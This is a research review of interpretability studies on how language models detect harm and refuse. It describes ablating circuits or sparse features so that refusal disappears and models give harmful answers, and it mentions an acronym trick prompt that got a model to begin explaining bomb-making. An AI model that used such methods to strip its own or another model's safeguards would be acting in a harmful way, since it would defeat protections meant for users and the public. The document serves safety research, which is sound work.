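COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes a long delay between recognizing a harmful prompt and refusing it in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 24 layers. By layer 7, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could tell harmful from harmless prompts with 91% accuracy. The decision to refuse did not settle until about layer 20. Steering was most effective in between, at layers 12 to 17.

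At layer 7, the classifier might partly be detecting alarming words, so intervention gives better evidence. Removing features that were active only on harmful prompts eliminated refusal, so the model seems to depend on them. Adding the same features to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, produced refusals by adding the harm direction. Their direction includes everything that differs on average between harmful and harmless requests, while the features may represent only an early stage of recognition.

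The model's mixture-of-experts design creates another problem for correlation networks. Each MLP block contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If an analyst records neurons in unused experts as zero, neurons in the same expert will appear to vary together because the router switches them on together. For example, if the router uses an expert on one prompt in eight, and two of its neurons have independent activations with a mean and standard deviation of 1 on those prompts, their correlation across all prompts is 0.47. A module could therefore just be an expert, so the analyst should also calculate correlations using only the prompts that activate that expert.

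### Prompts that separate harm from refusal

If a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, a component that detects harm and a component that drives refusal are active on the same prompts, so a co-activation graph will put them in one module even if they are 13 layers apart. Adding prompts on which the model makes mistakes weakens the link between them. The table gives the phi coefficient between a perfect harm detector and a perfect refusal driver for four sets of 100 prompts.

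| Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

With equal numbers of all four kinds, the correlation disappears. Most datasets are closer to the first row, and the correlation is still 0.8 when a model makes mistakes on a tenth of the prompts. Joad and colleagues tested their interventions on 50 prompts of each kind, but they selected sparse features using only refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. The selected features could therefore include harm detectors as well as features that drive refusal.

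Balanced prompts can introduce a different confounder. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, while harmful requests that it answers may be mildly worded or disguised. A neuron that responds to violent vocabulary would correlate more strongly with refusal than with harm, and the graph could include it among the neurons that drive refusal. Pairing prompts with similar wording would reduce this problem, and recording activations at both positions that Zhao and colleagues compared would also help.

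Another kind of prompt separates harm from refusal without relying on mistakes. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, the model chose a wrong option instead of refusing. A component active on these prompts might respond to harm or help withhold information, but it could not merely be producing an apology.

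### Tracing a circuit

An edge in a circuit has a direction and a causal meaning, because it records how far one component's output affects another through a particular path. To find the edges that matter, an experimenter compares a clean run, in which the model refuses, with a corrupted run, in which it does not. Patching one edge at a time would be slow, so many studies first estimate each edge's effect from gradients. They then test the selected edges together:

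F = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

N = [m(clean) − m(circuit removed)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Here m is a score such as the log-odds of refusal. F measures the circuit's sufficiency by keeping its edges at their clean values and giving all other edges their corrupted values. N measures the circuit's necessity by doing the reverse. If the score is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and 4 with only the circuit kept clean, F is 0.9.

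Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B produces its refusal direction at layer 15. Their corrupted run used the same harmful prompt with that direction erased. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956, scored 98.8% for sufficiency and 93.9% for necessity. Both scores were based on the strength of the refusal direction, so the researchers also tested a set of 3,000 edges on refusal itself.

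| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 selected edges ablated | −9.73 |
| Matched random edges ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated, refusal direction restored at layer 15 | 4.10 |

Restoring the model's position along a single direction recovered 94% of the loss. Ablating the edges reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. When only those edges kept their clean values, the rate was 95.3%. These results are much stronger evidence of a functional unit than a correlation, because the edges pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency and random edges do not.

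However, the circuit depends on both the comparison and the search method used to find it. Erasing a direction is different from replacing a harmful request with a harmless one, so these edges may not be the ones involved in first detecting harm. Searching separately before and after layer 15 gave a circuit of 10,699 edges that scored about 86% for sufficiency, while a direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connected edges for a similar score. Because the nodes are mostly whole attention and MLP outputs, the circuit does not identify the neurons involved.

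*SafeEvo* (2026) reports sparse refusal circuits even in models that have had only pretraining, the initial training on general text. Ablating these circuits reduced refusal rates to between 0% and 0.63% and increased harmful answers far more than ablating random components at the same density. If safety training builds on circuits that already exist, a graph of only the changes made by that training could miss part of the mechanism.

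### From neurons to sparse features

A circuit can have smaller nodes. Polysemantic neurons are awkward to interpret, so many studies use sparse features, like those that Deng and colleagues grouped by co-activation. The autoencoder's encoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild h:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

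Each d is a direction fixed by training, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. To ablate feature 2, an experimenter can subtract f₂d₂ from h, which leaves unchanged the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features can replace the block's neurons.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a transcoder with 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose edges estimate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. For "How do I make a bomb?", features for "bomb" and "make" combined to activate features for making a bomb. Those in turn activated features for requests about dangerous weapons, and then more general features for harmful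 requests and refusals. The refusal features promoted "I", the usual first word of the model's refusals.

A trick prompt asked the model to put together the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model began to answer, and its features for making a bomb were inactive when it wrote "bomb". When the researchers activated one of those features at that point, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. This causal evidence supports the link from a specific harm to refusal.

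Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential and strongly connected to one another. They formed several loose groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning later connects these to general features for harmful requests.

A correlation graph could miss this structure. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, divided equally among ten kinds of harm. Each kind has its own detector, while a general harm feature and a refusal feature are both active on all harmful prompts and no others. The phi coefficient is 1 between the general feature and the refusal feature, 0.23 between the general feature and any detector, and −0.05 between any two detectors. A strict threshold would group the general feature with refusal and leave out all ten detectors. The causal graph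 would keep the detectors and show that they feed the general feature.

Attribution graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The transcoder does not reproduce the model exactly, so each graph includes error nodes that nobody can interpret. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. On the trick prompt, the model eventually began a new sentence with "However" and refused. When the researchers suppressed the features for a new sentence, the model refused directly if they held attention fixed, but continued to comply if attention could change. The graph therefore left out an important part of how the refusal began.

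### Features that appear only after ablation

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched for features that the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B need in order to refuse. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they first chose the features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, adding more until removing the chosen features made the model give a harmful answer. They then discarded features that had little effect on the probability that the response would begin with "I".

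Removing the remaining features produced harmful answers to 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Across all prompts, the search selected 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features produced harmful answers to only five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama. The choice of features therefore matters, but these features were chosen for their similarity to the refusal direction, so removing them may largely repeat the effect of erasing that direction.

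Many of the selected features, including 77 of the 110 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed necessary. When the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features switches on others that compensate. A graph of the unmodified model would miss these backups.

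These features may not be backup harm detectors. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special formatting tokens after the first ablation, nearly always on the marker that opens the text. A token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the state at that marker contains no information about the request. The new activity may reflect a general disturbance. The features can still affect refusal. Amplifying them in Gemma made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it.

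The study also tested whether relationships between features help to find more of them. The researchers trained a model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using individual features and products of pairs of features:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is a feature's activation, wᵢ is its individual weight, and vᵢ is a list of 20 numbers that determines how the feature interacts with others. They looked for new features whose lists resembled those of the features already found. Removing only these new features produced harmful answers on 330 of 372 prompts in Llama, but on only eight prompts in Gemma.

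Features chosen by their individual weights in a linear classifier worked on only 101 prompts in Llama. This suggests that using relationships between features can help beyond ranking them individually, at least in that model. But the method that used relationships started from features already known to affect refusal, and the classifier method did not, which may explain much of the difference. A fairer comparison would start from the same features and link them by simple correlation.

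Features are also less stable than their labels suggest. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. Most of the features they found had descriptions about programming or punctuation. When people sorted features by kind of harm, their labels matched the activation-based labels only 13.42% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, so a missing feature may reflect the dictionary's training data rather than the model.

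### Circuits made of neurons

Sparse features seemed necessary partly because earlier circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace much of this difference to the use of the MLP block's output channels instead of the hidden neurons inside it. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, output channels required circuits about 100 times as large as hidden neurons did. The groups that Liu and colleagues found with independent component analysis also consisted of output channels, which may be one reason they needed so many to preserve performance.

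A better way of estimating influence closed most of the remaining gap. It holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed while calculating gradients and needs only one backward pass. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, both when the researchers removed those neurons and when they kept only those and set the rest to their average values. Circuits made of sparse features were no smaller.

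This makes neurons reasonable nodes for a correlation network. They are parts of the original model, so they involve no reconstruction error and do not change with an autoencoder's random seed. But verb agreement is a narrow, frequent task, and the neuron tests left attention intact. Refusal covers many topics and seems to depend heavily on attention, so its circuit could be much larger.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. They note that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them.

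Researchers could use a correlation network to do this clustering for refusal. They would start with neurons that interventions have already linked to refusal and measure their activations on harmful and harmless prompts, with refused and answered examples of each. The circuit's causal edges would then show which groups of neurons affect which others.
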